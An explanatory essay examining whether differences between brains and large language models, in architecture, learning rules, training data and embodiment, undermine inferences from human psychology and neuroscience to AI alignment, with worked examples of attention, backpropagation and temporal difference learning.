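# Differences between brains and deep learning systems as an objection to neuro-inspired alignment

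## What neuro-inspired alignment infers from brains, and the form of the objection

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Some researchers take a neuro-inspired approach, using findings about brains or human psychology to predict or shape what an AI system will pursue. Humans are the only generally intelligent agents we can study, and most of them care about other people to some degree, so they seem like a natural place to start. The usual objection is that today's AI systems differ too much from brains for these findings to apply. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a different architecture from brains and learn by different rules from different data. They also lack a body and the drives that evolution gave animals. A difference that weakens an inference from one system to another is called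 a disanalogy, and the dispute is about which of these disanalogies matter.

### An inference about empathy

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, proposed how people come to care about others and drew a consequence for AI. On this account, the brain builds a detailed model of the world but receives only a few crude reward signals. It cannot experience the reward of every situation it might meet, so it learns to estimate reward from whatever its world model currently represents. If the world model represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because pain is much the same thing whoever has it, then the brain applies the negative value of its own pain to hers as well, even if its innate rewards are wholly selfish.

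Millidge concluded that an AI with a learned estimate of reward could come to care about people by the same route if it represents human experiences much as it represents its own. Training on human text should help with this, but being in a data centre without a human body should hinder it. Millidge called the argument "pretty speculative".

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of the brain, rejects the account of humans on which the inference rests. *Against empathy-by-default* compares tofu with feta, which look alike and are both food. Liking one does not make an adult like the other, because the adult learns to tell them apart once they taste different. Similarly, a small child who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing another child hugged, but the sight brings no innate reward, and the child soon learns not to expect one. Byrnes concludes that lasting concern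 for others needs a specific mechanism that evolution supplied, and that an AI without one could understand people's feelings and remain indifferent to them.

*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults on whether people come to value someone's welfare when that person's happiness predicts their own reward. According to a summary from USC Dornsife, the researchers' college, they do, and the added concern outlasted the rewards. This persistence is a mild difficulty for Byrnes, who expects quick correction, though the effect was subtle. Because the participants had already cared about other people for decades, the experiments cannot settle whether such concern needs an evolved mechanism to get started.

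Millidge and Byrnes disagree mainly about people, and their different expectations for AI follow from that. To see why, it helps to know roughly how language models come to behave as they do and how people come to want things.

### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each simple unit in the network influences others. A large model has many billions of weights. They start out random, so the model's output is noise at first.

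In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs the network over a very large body of mostly human writing, compares the network's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. Byrnes (2025) noted in *Foom & Doom 2* that this procedure is odd because it turns observations directly into behaviour. The model outputs a word in a certain place because a human writer put that word in a similar place. This is imitative learning, and it doesn't use rewards for consequences.

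Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer, while in reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, it comes from a program that checks an answer such as a proof or a piece of code.

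Byrnes illustrated how much each training stage contributes with invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after human feedback and 30% after training on verifiable rewards. On these guesses, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten. Counting powers of ten somewhat overstates pretraining's contribution, since the last two and a half turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that often does. Byrnes also allowed that the balance could shift if developers expanded training on verifiable rewards. The balance matters for alignment because a model's behaviour depends on what people write when it learns by imitation, and on whatever earns a high score when it learns by reinforcement.

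### How a person comes to want things

People are born finding some things rewarding, such as food when they are hungry, and others aversive, such as pain. Byrnes attributes these innate responses mainly to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the steering subsystem. Much of the cortex probably begins with little or no content and builds its model of the world from experience. Millidge's account of empathy starts from the same division between innate rewards and learned content.

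People come to want many things that no innate reward specifies. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to this moment, such as the decision to meet or the idea of telling a joke. If this happens often enough, the person develops a lasting inclination towards the friend, which certain situations activate. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, treats human values as a collection of such inclinations, or "shards".

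A person's development and a language model's training both involve learning and reward, but in a different order and in different proportions. People receive rewards from birth as they learn, while a language model receives none during pretraining.

### Prediction, borrowed mechanisms and borrowed methods

Researchers put brain science to three different uses, and the objection does not threaten them equally.

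The objection is most serious for attempts to predict from human psychology what a trained model will want. These predictions must assume that whatever produces the want in people is also at work in the model. Nobody deliberately put that mechanism there, so the predictions depend entirely on how similar the two systems already are.

A designer who borrows a mechanism makes no such assumption. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposed giving AI systems an intrinsic motivation for kindness, defined as altruism that seeks to maximise the reward of others. The lack of this motivation in current models is not an objection, because the proposal is to add it. Differences between brains and AI systems still matter for engineering, since a mechanism that works in a brain may depend on other parts of the brain that the new system lacks. Byrnes wants to write a reward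 function that would make kindness and norm-following seem good in themselves to a future brain-like AI, and he describes writing such code as an unsolved problem. Designers also have to choose what to copy. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, pointed out that humans wage war and favour their own groups, and recommended copying selected properties of the brain rather than the whole.

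The objection is weakest against methods of study borrowed from neuroscience. Neuroscientists record from cells while an animal performs a task, then stimulate or silence some of them to see what changes. The same procedure makes sense for any network whose parts can be measured and altered, whether or not it has anything like human motives. Researchers can check directly whether the method gives correct answers about the network.

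The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues lists eight proposals. Seven would transfer something from brains, minds or their evolution to AI, for instance by inferring the brain's reward functions. The eighth would use neuroscience methods to examine the internals of AI systems. None of the eight is a forecast of the goals an existing language model will have, so refuting every such forecast would leave most of the programme intact.

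### The argument from analogy

A forecast of this kind is an argument from analogy. In the general form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out, two systems share certain known features, one of them has a further feature, and the other therefore plausibly has it too. With the hidden assumptions written in, the inference about empathy runs as follows:

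1. People have a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward.
2. In people, these two things together bring about concern for others.
3. A given AI system also has a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward.
4. The system does not differ from people in any way that would stop these two things from bringing about concern for others.
5. Therefore the system will plausibly have concern for others, or something similar.

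"Plausibly" can mean that the conclusion is now somewhat more likely, or only that it deserves investigation. Byrnes's comparison of tofu with feta challenges premise 2, the account of people. The objection from differences usually challenges premise 4, but it can also challenge premise 3, since a language model fresh from pretraining has never received a reward and so has had none to estimate.

Counting the differences between two systems does not show whether they are too different for an analogy to hold. Similarities are no easier to count. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too. A difference can also make the conclusion more likely. Microbes live in frozen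 Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of life on Mars. Ancient Mars was probably warmer than Mars is today, and so less like Antarctica, but it was more likely to have life because cold makes life harder to sustain.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on analogy in the 1960s, proposed causal conditions instead. The shared features must be causally connected to the inferred one, and the second system must not be known to lack any property essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved as it flows. Paul Bartha (2010) tied the condition more closely to the particular argument. On his account, one first states what connects the features in the familiar system, then asks whether a "critical disanalogy" breaks that connection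 in the new one.

These conditions give a test for inferences about motivation. A difference between brains and deep learning systems defeats such an inference only if it lies on the causal path to the inferred property, meaning that it removes something that produces the property in people or adds something that prevents it.

One objection to Hesse in the encyclopedia entry also applies here: some good analogies rest on no known cause. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and inferred that metal points would attract lightning too. He had a strong correlation but no mechanism. Such reasoning is of little use for human motives, because the creatures known to care about one another all have brains, bodies and evolved drives, and correlation cannot show which of these is needed. Evidence from birds helps a little. Crows and their relatives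 appear to console one another, and birds have a pallium where mammals have a cortex, so a mammalian cortex is probably not required for caring.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Birds and aeroplanes illustrate the test. A bird's wing is curved and meets the air at a slight angle; it pushes air downwards, and the air pushes the wing up. An aeroplane has no feathers, but this does not affect an inference from birds to aeroplanes about lift, because a metal surface of the right shape deflects air just as well. A flat or badly angled wing would affect the inference, because shape and angle help produce the lift.

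Whether a difference matters depends on the property being inferred. Feathers also keep a bird warm, so their absence would undermine an inference from birds that an aeroplane's cabin will stay warm at altitude. Differences between brains and language models therefore cannot be judged damaging or harmless in general. The lack of a body may invalidate an inference about hunger but be irrelevant to one about how a reward estimate generalises.

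The conclusion of a defeated inference can still be true, because the second system may acquire the same property in a different way. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* gives an example from AI. A decade ago, researchers took inspiration from the brain's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and recurrent networks seemed to be the way forward for language. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, succeeded without those connections.

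The comparison with flight in one respect makes neuro-inspired alignment look better founded than it is. Engineers understand lift well enough to say which features of a wing produce it, but nobody has an equally secure theory of why people care about each other. The two accounts above disagree about whether it matters that deep learning systems lack evolved social drives. It matters if Byrnes is right that those drives help cause people to care about each other, but not if Millidge is right that what counts is how closely a system's representations of itself and of people overlap.

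### The objection and three replies

For language models, the objection is that the causes of human motives are missing or work differently, so findings about those motives are of little help in predicting what a model will pursue. Byrnes holds a version of this objection. He calls pretraining "profoundly disanalogous" to how brains work, and expects findings about the brain to apply to a future kind of AI that learns the way brains do. Defenders of neuro-inspired alignment have answered the objection in three ways.

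One reply is that brains and deep learning systems can face the same problem. Millidge's argument is an example, since any agent that must estimate rewards it has never experienced faces the same task as the brain, whatever the agent is made of. Mineault and colleagues sort their proposals by Marr's levels, a scheme from neuroscience that separates the problem a system solves from how it solves it.

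In *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) appeal to shared principles of learning. Filan (2023), interviewing Pope, described their approach as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime, so that how humans form values is evidence about how a trained network could acquire values.

The remaining reply is that a language model can acquire human-like properties from human text, even though it works differently from a brain. Byrnes himself accepts this for current models. He argues that a model that learns to reproduce human behaviour also picks up the human-like desires and habits that underlie it. He expects this argument to apply less as training relies more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation.

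## Differences in architecture, learning rules, training data and embodiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this objection in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* they argue that an AI has a "radically different architecture and origin" from a child and so would not respond to an upbringing as a child does. They cite the Soviet attempt to raise a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man, which they think failed because a baby's brain already contains a complicated set of drives that determine how any lesson affects it. On their view, the lessons that make some children kind depend on something an AI lacks.

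Some less pessimistic researchers accept part of this. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was speaking for himself, said in a December 2025 talk that AIs are "built very different from humans", and that it would not be very surprising if their motives were not fully human-like. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes warns against extrapolating from language models to reinforcement learning agents, a category in which he includes the brain.

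"Architecture" and "origin" are too broad to identify a cause of human motives, so the objection has to be assessed one difference at a time.

### Architecture

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a fixed sequence of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes three further vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query *q* with the key *kⱼ* of every token *j* so far, and turns each comparison into a weight:

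*aⱼ* = exp(*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights add up to 1. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. In "Anna filled the kettle because she was thirsty", the token "she" may give most of its weight to "Anna", so the vector for "she" carries information about who was thirsty. A small network then processes each vector separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. After the last layer, the model returns its probabilities for the next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, keeping the earlier keys and values in memory.

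Transformers compute very differently from brains. Most operations in neural networks multiply activity by connection strengths, but attention multiplies one set of activities by another, which The Transmitter describes as awkward to implement with neurons. A transformer has no activity of its own between tokens and no sense of elapsed time. ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it uses an outside tool. A transformer's working memory consists of the text so far and the vectors stored for that text.

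A human brain is always active. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), it has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, and runs on roughly 20 watts. Its signals travel in loops as well as forwards. Its neurons differ in shape, timing and the chemicals they release, and some of those chemicals spread widely and change how whole regions respond for seconds or minutes. A deep network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Even the neuron that signals when a maggot's body has stretched too far has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. Artificial neurons descend from a 1943 theory that the science historian Matthew Cobb called "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired.

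It is less clear that these differences affect a system's goals. If one biological neuron computes what takes an artificial network several layers, the network can compensate by having more layers. Recurrence is more likely to matter, because an intention or a mood may persist in a person as continuing neural activity, whereas a transformer must reconstruct any such state from the text and stored vectors each time it produces a token. Still, a system that rereads its own plan at every step can pursue that plan for a long time.

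Split-brain patients provide a rough test of whether human values survive a large change in architecture. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' cortex, and their values remain recognisably human. But the operation spares the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes considers responsible for those values, so it cannot show that values would survive a change to those parts.

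Yudkowsky and Soares argue more specifically that architecture can shape motives by affecting which internal solution training finds. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* they observe that people predict what an angry friend will do partly by letting themselves become a little angry and noticing what they feel like doing. This works because both people have the same basic brain structure. A language model begins training without that structure, so it must work out human behaviour from scratch, and they think the most effective way to do that will not involve becoming angry.

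This is a reason for doubt, but it does not show which solution training finds. A network that starts with nothing like a human mind could still acquire parts of one over trillions of tokens. Carlsmith argues that pretraining on human writing gives a model human-like concepts, and that its preferences could form around them. Animals shaped by natural selection, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness to adopt as a goal.

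### Learning rules

The credit assignment problem is determining which of a network's connections should change, and in which direction, after the network produces a bad output. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, compares it to working out which moves lost a game of chess. Deep learning solves the problem with backpropagation.

Suppose an input of 1 reaches two hidden neurons through weights of 2 and 1, so their activities are 2 and 1. They connect to an output neuron through weights of 3 and −1. The output is therefore 3×2 − 1×1 = 5. If the correct answer was 4, the error is 1. Training tries to reduce half the square of this error, and backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributes to it:

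1. For each output weight, multiply the output error by the activity of the hidden neuron it comes from. This gives 1×2 = 2 and 1×1 = 1.
2. Send the output error back through the same output weights to obtain an error for each hidden neuron. This gives 1×3 = 3 and 1×(−1) = −1. The first neuron was too active, and the second was not active enough.
3. For each input weight, multiply the hidden neuron's error by the input. This gives 3 and −1.
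4. Move each weight a small step in the opposite direction to its result. With a step of one hundredth, the output weights become 2.98 and −1.01, and the input weights become 1.97 and 1.01.

The output is now about 4.85, so the error has fallen from 1 to 0.85. Real networks also pass each neuron's input through a curved function φ, and the error going back has to be multiplied by the slope of that curve. The general form of step 2, as *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) gives it, is

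δ_ℓ = φ′(u_ℓ) ⊙ Wᵀδ_(ℓ+1)

where δ_ℓ is the list of errors for layer ℓ, u_ℓ is the list of inputs its neurons receive, W holds the weights from that layer to the next, the superscript T means that the errors travel through those weights in reverse, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item.

Neuroscientists doubt that neurons can carry out backpropagation exactly. It sends errors back through the same weights used in the forward direction, but synapses mostly carry signals one way, and it is hard to see how a separate return path would come to have matching strengths. Backpropagation also computes an output before correcting the network, whereas neurons signal continuously, so returning errors could get mixed up with incoming sensory signals. A neuron receives its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites. *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment* (2026)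 notes that exact backpropagation would require a different error for every compartment of this tree, whereas a real neuron more likely receives a crude broadcast signal.

The crudest broadcast would send every neuron the same signal, such as a release of dopamine after a success. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* that this kind of learning works but is inefficient. In the example above, a single signal that the output was wrong would not specify that one hidden neuron should be less active and the other more active. The network would have to arrive at those changes by varying its activity at random over many attempts.

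Theorists have therefore looked for something in between. In a 2020 review, *Backpropagation and the Brain*, Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested that feedback connections nudge neurons towards activity that would have produced a better output. Each neuron could then learn from the difference between its activity with and without the nudge, so the brain would not have to transmit explicit errors. To keep feedback from corrupting sensory signals, models have given it weak connections, different timing or separate neurons. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* also lists models that send feedback to a separate part of the same neuron, or that predict it and cancel it out. In the 2026 model of cortical error neurons, dedicated cells carry errors from one area to another, as backpropagation requires. Predictive coding, an older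 family of models, instead computes errors within each area by comparing predictions from higher areas with input from lower ones.

These approximations differ in what they learn from the same experience. In 2024 Yuhang Song, Millidge and colleagues described prospective configuration, in which neurons first settle into the activity that fits the correct outcome and the weights then change to preserve it. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the activity changes as a result. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects both to hear water and to smell salmon. One day an ear injury prevents it from hearing the water, although it can still smell the fish. Backpropagation weakens connections that serve both expectations, so the bear wrongly expects less smell next time. Prospective configuration corrects the expected sound and adjusts other connections to keep the expected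 smell unchanged. If brains learn this way, they may generalise differently from transformers even when given the same training data.

### An experiment on teaching signals in mice

Until recently, nobody could directly test whether the brain sends individual neurons their own error signals, because nobody knew which neurons should become more or less active for an animal to improve. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by choosing how each neuron would affect the task. They connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen, so that activity in one group of neurons rotated the pattern towards a target and activity in the other group rotated it away. The six mice received a sugary reward for reaching the target, and they learned to do so.

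The researchers recorded activity near each neuron's cell body and further out along its dendrite, where theorists had expected feedback to arrive. When the pattern moved towards the target, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the neurons that helped and relatively weak in those that hindered. This reversed when the pattern moved away. The relationship held in all six mice. In further experiments, activating cells that inhibit these dendrites eliminated the opposing signals and disrupted learning.

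This resembles step 2 of the worked example, in which one output error produced opposite corrections for two neurons. The finding makes it much harder to argue that brains have only a general broadcast. The match with backpropagation is partial, though, because the dendritic signals followed how the error was changing, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. The signals were also faint, and the researchers could use them to predict whether an attempt would succeed with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Francioni and colleagues leave open where the signals come from and whether they directly change synapses or only help with the task at that moment. Inhibiting the dendrites could also have impaired learning by removing something other than the teaching signal. *Nature* published the finished study in February 2026.

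What counts as an error probably matters more for motivation than how the error reaches a neuron. The mice were learning to obtain sugar, which their brains already treated as rewarding, while a language model in pretraining is learning to match the next token. This difference would remain even if the cortex turned out to run backpropagation exactly. Byrnes is referring to it when he contrasts imitation with learning from reward.

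### Different hardware and similar circuits

Millidge, who credits much of the idea to the researcher Jacob Cannell, thinks that most differences between brains and deep learning systems come from their hardware. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on very little energy and learn from one stream of experience as it happens. Sparse wiring and slow signals suit these limits. Graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems, can use much more power and multiply large tables of numbers extremely fast, but they lose time moving data to and from memory. Millidge estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip performs at least as many operations per second as a brain, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with the brain's one to ten trillion synapses.

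On this view, brains and transformers do similar work in different ways. The brain refines a signal by passing it repeatedly through the same circuit, while a transformer passes it once through many layers that approximate those repetitions. Cannell argued in 2015 that the cortex is a general learning machine whose specialised circuits come mostly from training. If so, a different learning rule should produce similar circuits when applied to the same task. Millidge admits he states the case more strongly than he believes it, and concedes that learning from one example at a time may have given brains some algorithms that AI systems lack.

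The clearest support comes from vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles. Networks trained by backpropagation to recognise objects also develop edge detectors in their early layers, without being programmed to. Some of the wider resemblance is by design, since Quanta Magazine reports that a simplified version of Hubel and Wiesel's model is at the core of these networks.

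In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues more broadly that the space of minds that work well is fairly small, because the most competent AI systems all use much the same architecture. This is weak evidence about brains, because the architecture those AI systems share is the transformer. Developers also copy each other, so the similarity partly reflects a common starting point. Viteri acknowledges that neurons, unlike machine learning models, have to learn in a largely decentralised way.

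The evidence from vision does not extend easily to motives. Detecting edges helps almost any system that has to recognise objects, whatever its goals, but concern for other people is not useful in every task. Two systems could also share the preference for simple explanations that helps any learner generalise, and still pursue different goals. A chess program can use the same search to win or to lose, depending on how its code scores the final position. Similar circuits would support an inference about human motives only if the two systems also had similar reasons to develop those motives.

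### Training data

A child encounters at most roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in training language models on small amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or around 110,000 times as many as the child encounters. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025 and trained on 36 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 270,000. These ratios are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the training sets include code and many languages, in which a token corresponds to a different amount of text.

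Comparing word counts leaves out most of what children learn from, because they also see, touch, move and find out what happens when they act. Evolution may also count as earlier training. Leo Kozachkov, a computational neuroscientist, raised this question about energy in Quanta Magazine, asking whether comparisons between brains and AI were "comparing apples to oranges". The same uncertainty affects comparisons of data. If hundreds of millions of years of selection count, the brain's training has been very long, although the results had to pass through a genome far too small to specify every synapse.

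The BabyLM competition tests how much it matters for learning language that models train on far more words than children hear. Entrants train models on 100 million words or fewer, including children's books, conversation and speech addressed to children. One test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. In the first round, in 2023, the organisers found that the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Presenting the text in order of difficulty, as one might teach a child, mostly did not help. In the 2024 round, no entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, and performance rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training.

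A network can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, so it doesn't need an enormous training set to do so. But the leading early models were trained on the same text many times over, unlike any child, and from 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes. The tests also covered only grammar, language understanding and some knowledge of the world, so they don't show whether a model trained on a child's amount of text would develop anything like a child's wants.

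The content of the training data is more likely to matter for motives than its quantity. A child learns as one person who faces the consequences of their own actions, whereas a language model learns to continue the writing of millions of people who want different things. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that predicting many people needs different machinery from being one of them. Accurately predicting a process does not require copying it. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a person who can predict what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine instructions and executing them one by one, as a computer does.

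The same post imagines an alien civilisation that trains a transformer on its own internet. The model should think more like our language models if architecture is decisive, and more like the aliens if data is. The second possibility is more encouraging for neuro-inspired alignment, because training on human text would then make a model's thinking somewhat human despite all the differences between its mechanisms and the brain's. The programming example shows that this does not always happen, but it doesn't show how often it does.

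### Embodiment

The philosopher Anthony Chemero argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 that language models differ from human minds because they have no bodies. A living body needs food and warmth to survive and can be injured, so things in the world are good or bad for it. On Chemero's view, this is why things matter to people, and a system for which nothing is good or bad does not care about anything, even if it writes fluently about caring.

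In 2024, Giovanni Pezzulo, Karl Friston and colleagues made a related argument about meaning, that animals learn what things are by acting on them for a purpose. A child grasps a cup, drops it and drinks from it, and later connects the word "cup" to that experience. A language model has no such experience and learns the word passively from descriptions that others have written. Cobb says more bluntly in Quanta Magazine that a maggot "knows things about the outside world in a way that no computer does".

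Chemero's argument is the more serious one for alignment. A language model may understand cups less well than a child does, but this need not affect what it pursues. If concern depends on having a body that can be harmed, however, language models lack a cause of human motivation, and inferences from people to language models don't meet Hesse's conditions. Chemero's argument is also harder to test, since nobody has observed concern without a living body.

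Byrnes describes himself as somewhere in the middle of the debate over whether intelligence requires embodiment. He says an AI will need some way to act, but this could be as simple as summoning a book and opening it at a chosen page, which doesn't take a whole body. He cites the Irish writer Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who had lifelong quadriplegia and became an acclaimed author and poet. If some aspect of embodiment proves necessary, Byrnes says, designers could give an AI a virtual or robot body, and if hormones matter, they could write code that does the same job.

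Nolan's example is strong evidence against the idea that a mind needs normal control of its limbs. It is much weaker evidence against Chemero, because a person with quadriplegia still has a living body that gets hungry and tired, and a brain with the usual innate rewards. Byrnes would not dispute this, since he traces even the desire for justice to such rewards. He points out that if MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, always received zero reward, it would produce random outputs forever and never "start fighting for justice".

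Giving a future AI a simulated body would remove the difference in embodiment only if its designers knew which bodily signals shape what people care about. Current language models have no such body, so this would not support inferences about them.

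## The reply from Marr's levels: the same problem solved by different means

The edge detectors found in both cats and artificial networks suggest that different hardware can reach similar solutions to the same task. The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to think about such cases in his 1982 book *Vision*, which proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level is the representations and steps that approximate this solution, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to AI.

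Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. Marr argued that addition is the right operation because it is the one that meets shoppers' expectations. The order in which the cashier enters the items should not change the total, buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. At the algorithmic level, a register might store prices as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying where necessary, or it might store them in binary. At the implementation level, it might use toothed wheels or transistors. A child adding a column of figures may use the same algorithm as the register, but with neurons.

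Anyone who knows that a machine adds can predict its answer to 3 + 4 without knowing what it is made of. Defenders of neuro-inspired alignment hope to predict motives in the same way. If a system's motives depend only on the problem it solves or the algorithm it uses, differences in hardware alone don't undermine inferences from people to deep learning systems. The brain's slow signals and sparse wiring would matter only if they changed the algorithm. Differences in training data and rewards would still matter, because they help define the problem.

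### Functionalism and multiple realizability

This reply is related to functionalism, the philosophical view that something is a mental state because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. Hilary Putnam developed the view in the 1960s. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) places his 1960 work among the origins of cognitive science, whose early practitioners thought neuroscience was premature until people knew which algorithms neurons carry out.

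Putnam later argued that pain could not be a particular physical state of the brain, because mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all need to share that state to feel pain. More plausibly, different physical states play the same role in different animals, which philosophers call multiple realizability. If motives are also multiply realizable, a machine could in principle have them, though it does not follow that any existing machine does.

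Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), doubt that multiple realization is as common as functionalists assume. Shapiro's best-known illustration uses corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design remove corks in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to how they work. A corkscrew with two wings and a waiter's corkscrew with one lever do work differently, but they may have little in common beyond removing corks, and studying the wings of one would reveal nothing about the other.

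This poses a dilemma for the reply when it is applied to AI. If brains and language models differ only as steel differs from aluminium, findings should carry over, but someone has to show that the differences are that small. If they differ as the two designs do, a description that fits both may be too general to yield interesting predictions. The best answer would be an example of very different systems sharing a description that does yield them, and learning from reward is a promising candidate.

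### One learning rule at three levels

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it expected. At the computational level, the problem is to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation, or state, with later rewards counting for less than sooner ones. This estimate is the state's value, *V*.

An algorithm for this problem is temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. When the learner moves from state *s* to the next state *s′* and receives reward *r*, it calculates

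δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the old estimate, and *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) is a new estimate made one step later with more information. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to *V*(*s*), so a better outcome than expected raises the estimated value of the state that came before it.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then receives juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let the learner add half of each error to its estimate. The light comes on after a long, unpredictable wait, so for simplicity we keep the value of waiting at 0.

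| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | δ when the light appears | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice comes | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

The positive error moves from the juice to the light, and a missing reward produces a negative error.

At the implementation level, midbrain neurons that release dopamine behave much like this. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe the recordings from macaques that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published in 1997. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it decreased when the reward failed to arrive.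 *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* describes the transfer of the response from reward to cue as among the most compelling evidence for the theory.

The theory also explains an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a light added to the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise and δ is close to 0. When Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of the expected reward, the rats did learn about the added cue. Any system that learns only from prediction errors should show blocking, whatever its hardware, so the shared description makes a prediction that isn't obvious.

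### Challenges to the dopamine account

Later experiments have complicated this account. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught two groups of 19 thirsty mice that a tone preceded sugar water. One group waited about a minute between trials and the other about ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both took about an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone also emerged in about a tenth as many trials in the second group.

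Standard temporal difference learning does not predict this. The modeller chooses what fraction of δ the learner adds on each trial, and the theory does not make that fraction ten times larger when rewards are ten times further apart. Burke and colleagues favour a model in which each reward triggers learning about what came before it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes dopamine in this rival account as conveying a causal association between an event and a reward, not a prediction error.

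The dispute is still open. Qian and colleagues found that animals unlearn a link between a cue and a reward faster when extra rewards arrive without a cue than when they follow a different cue, and took this as evidence that the brain predicts forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* counters that animals may treat the two cues as equivalent, in which case rewards after the second cue would help preserve the original link.

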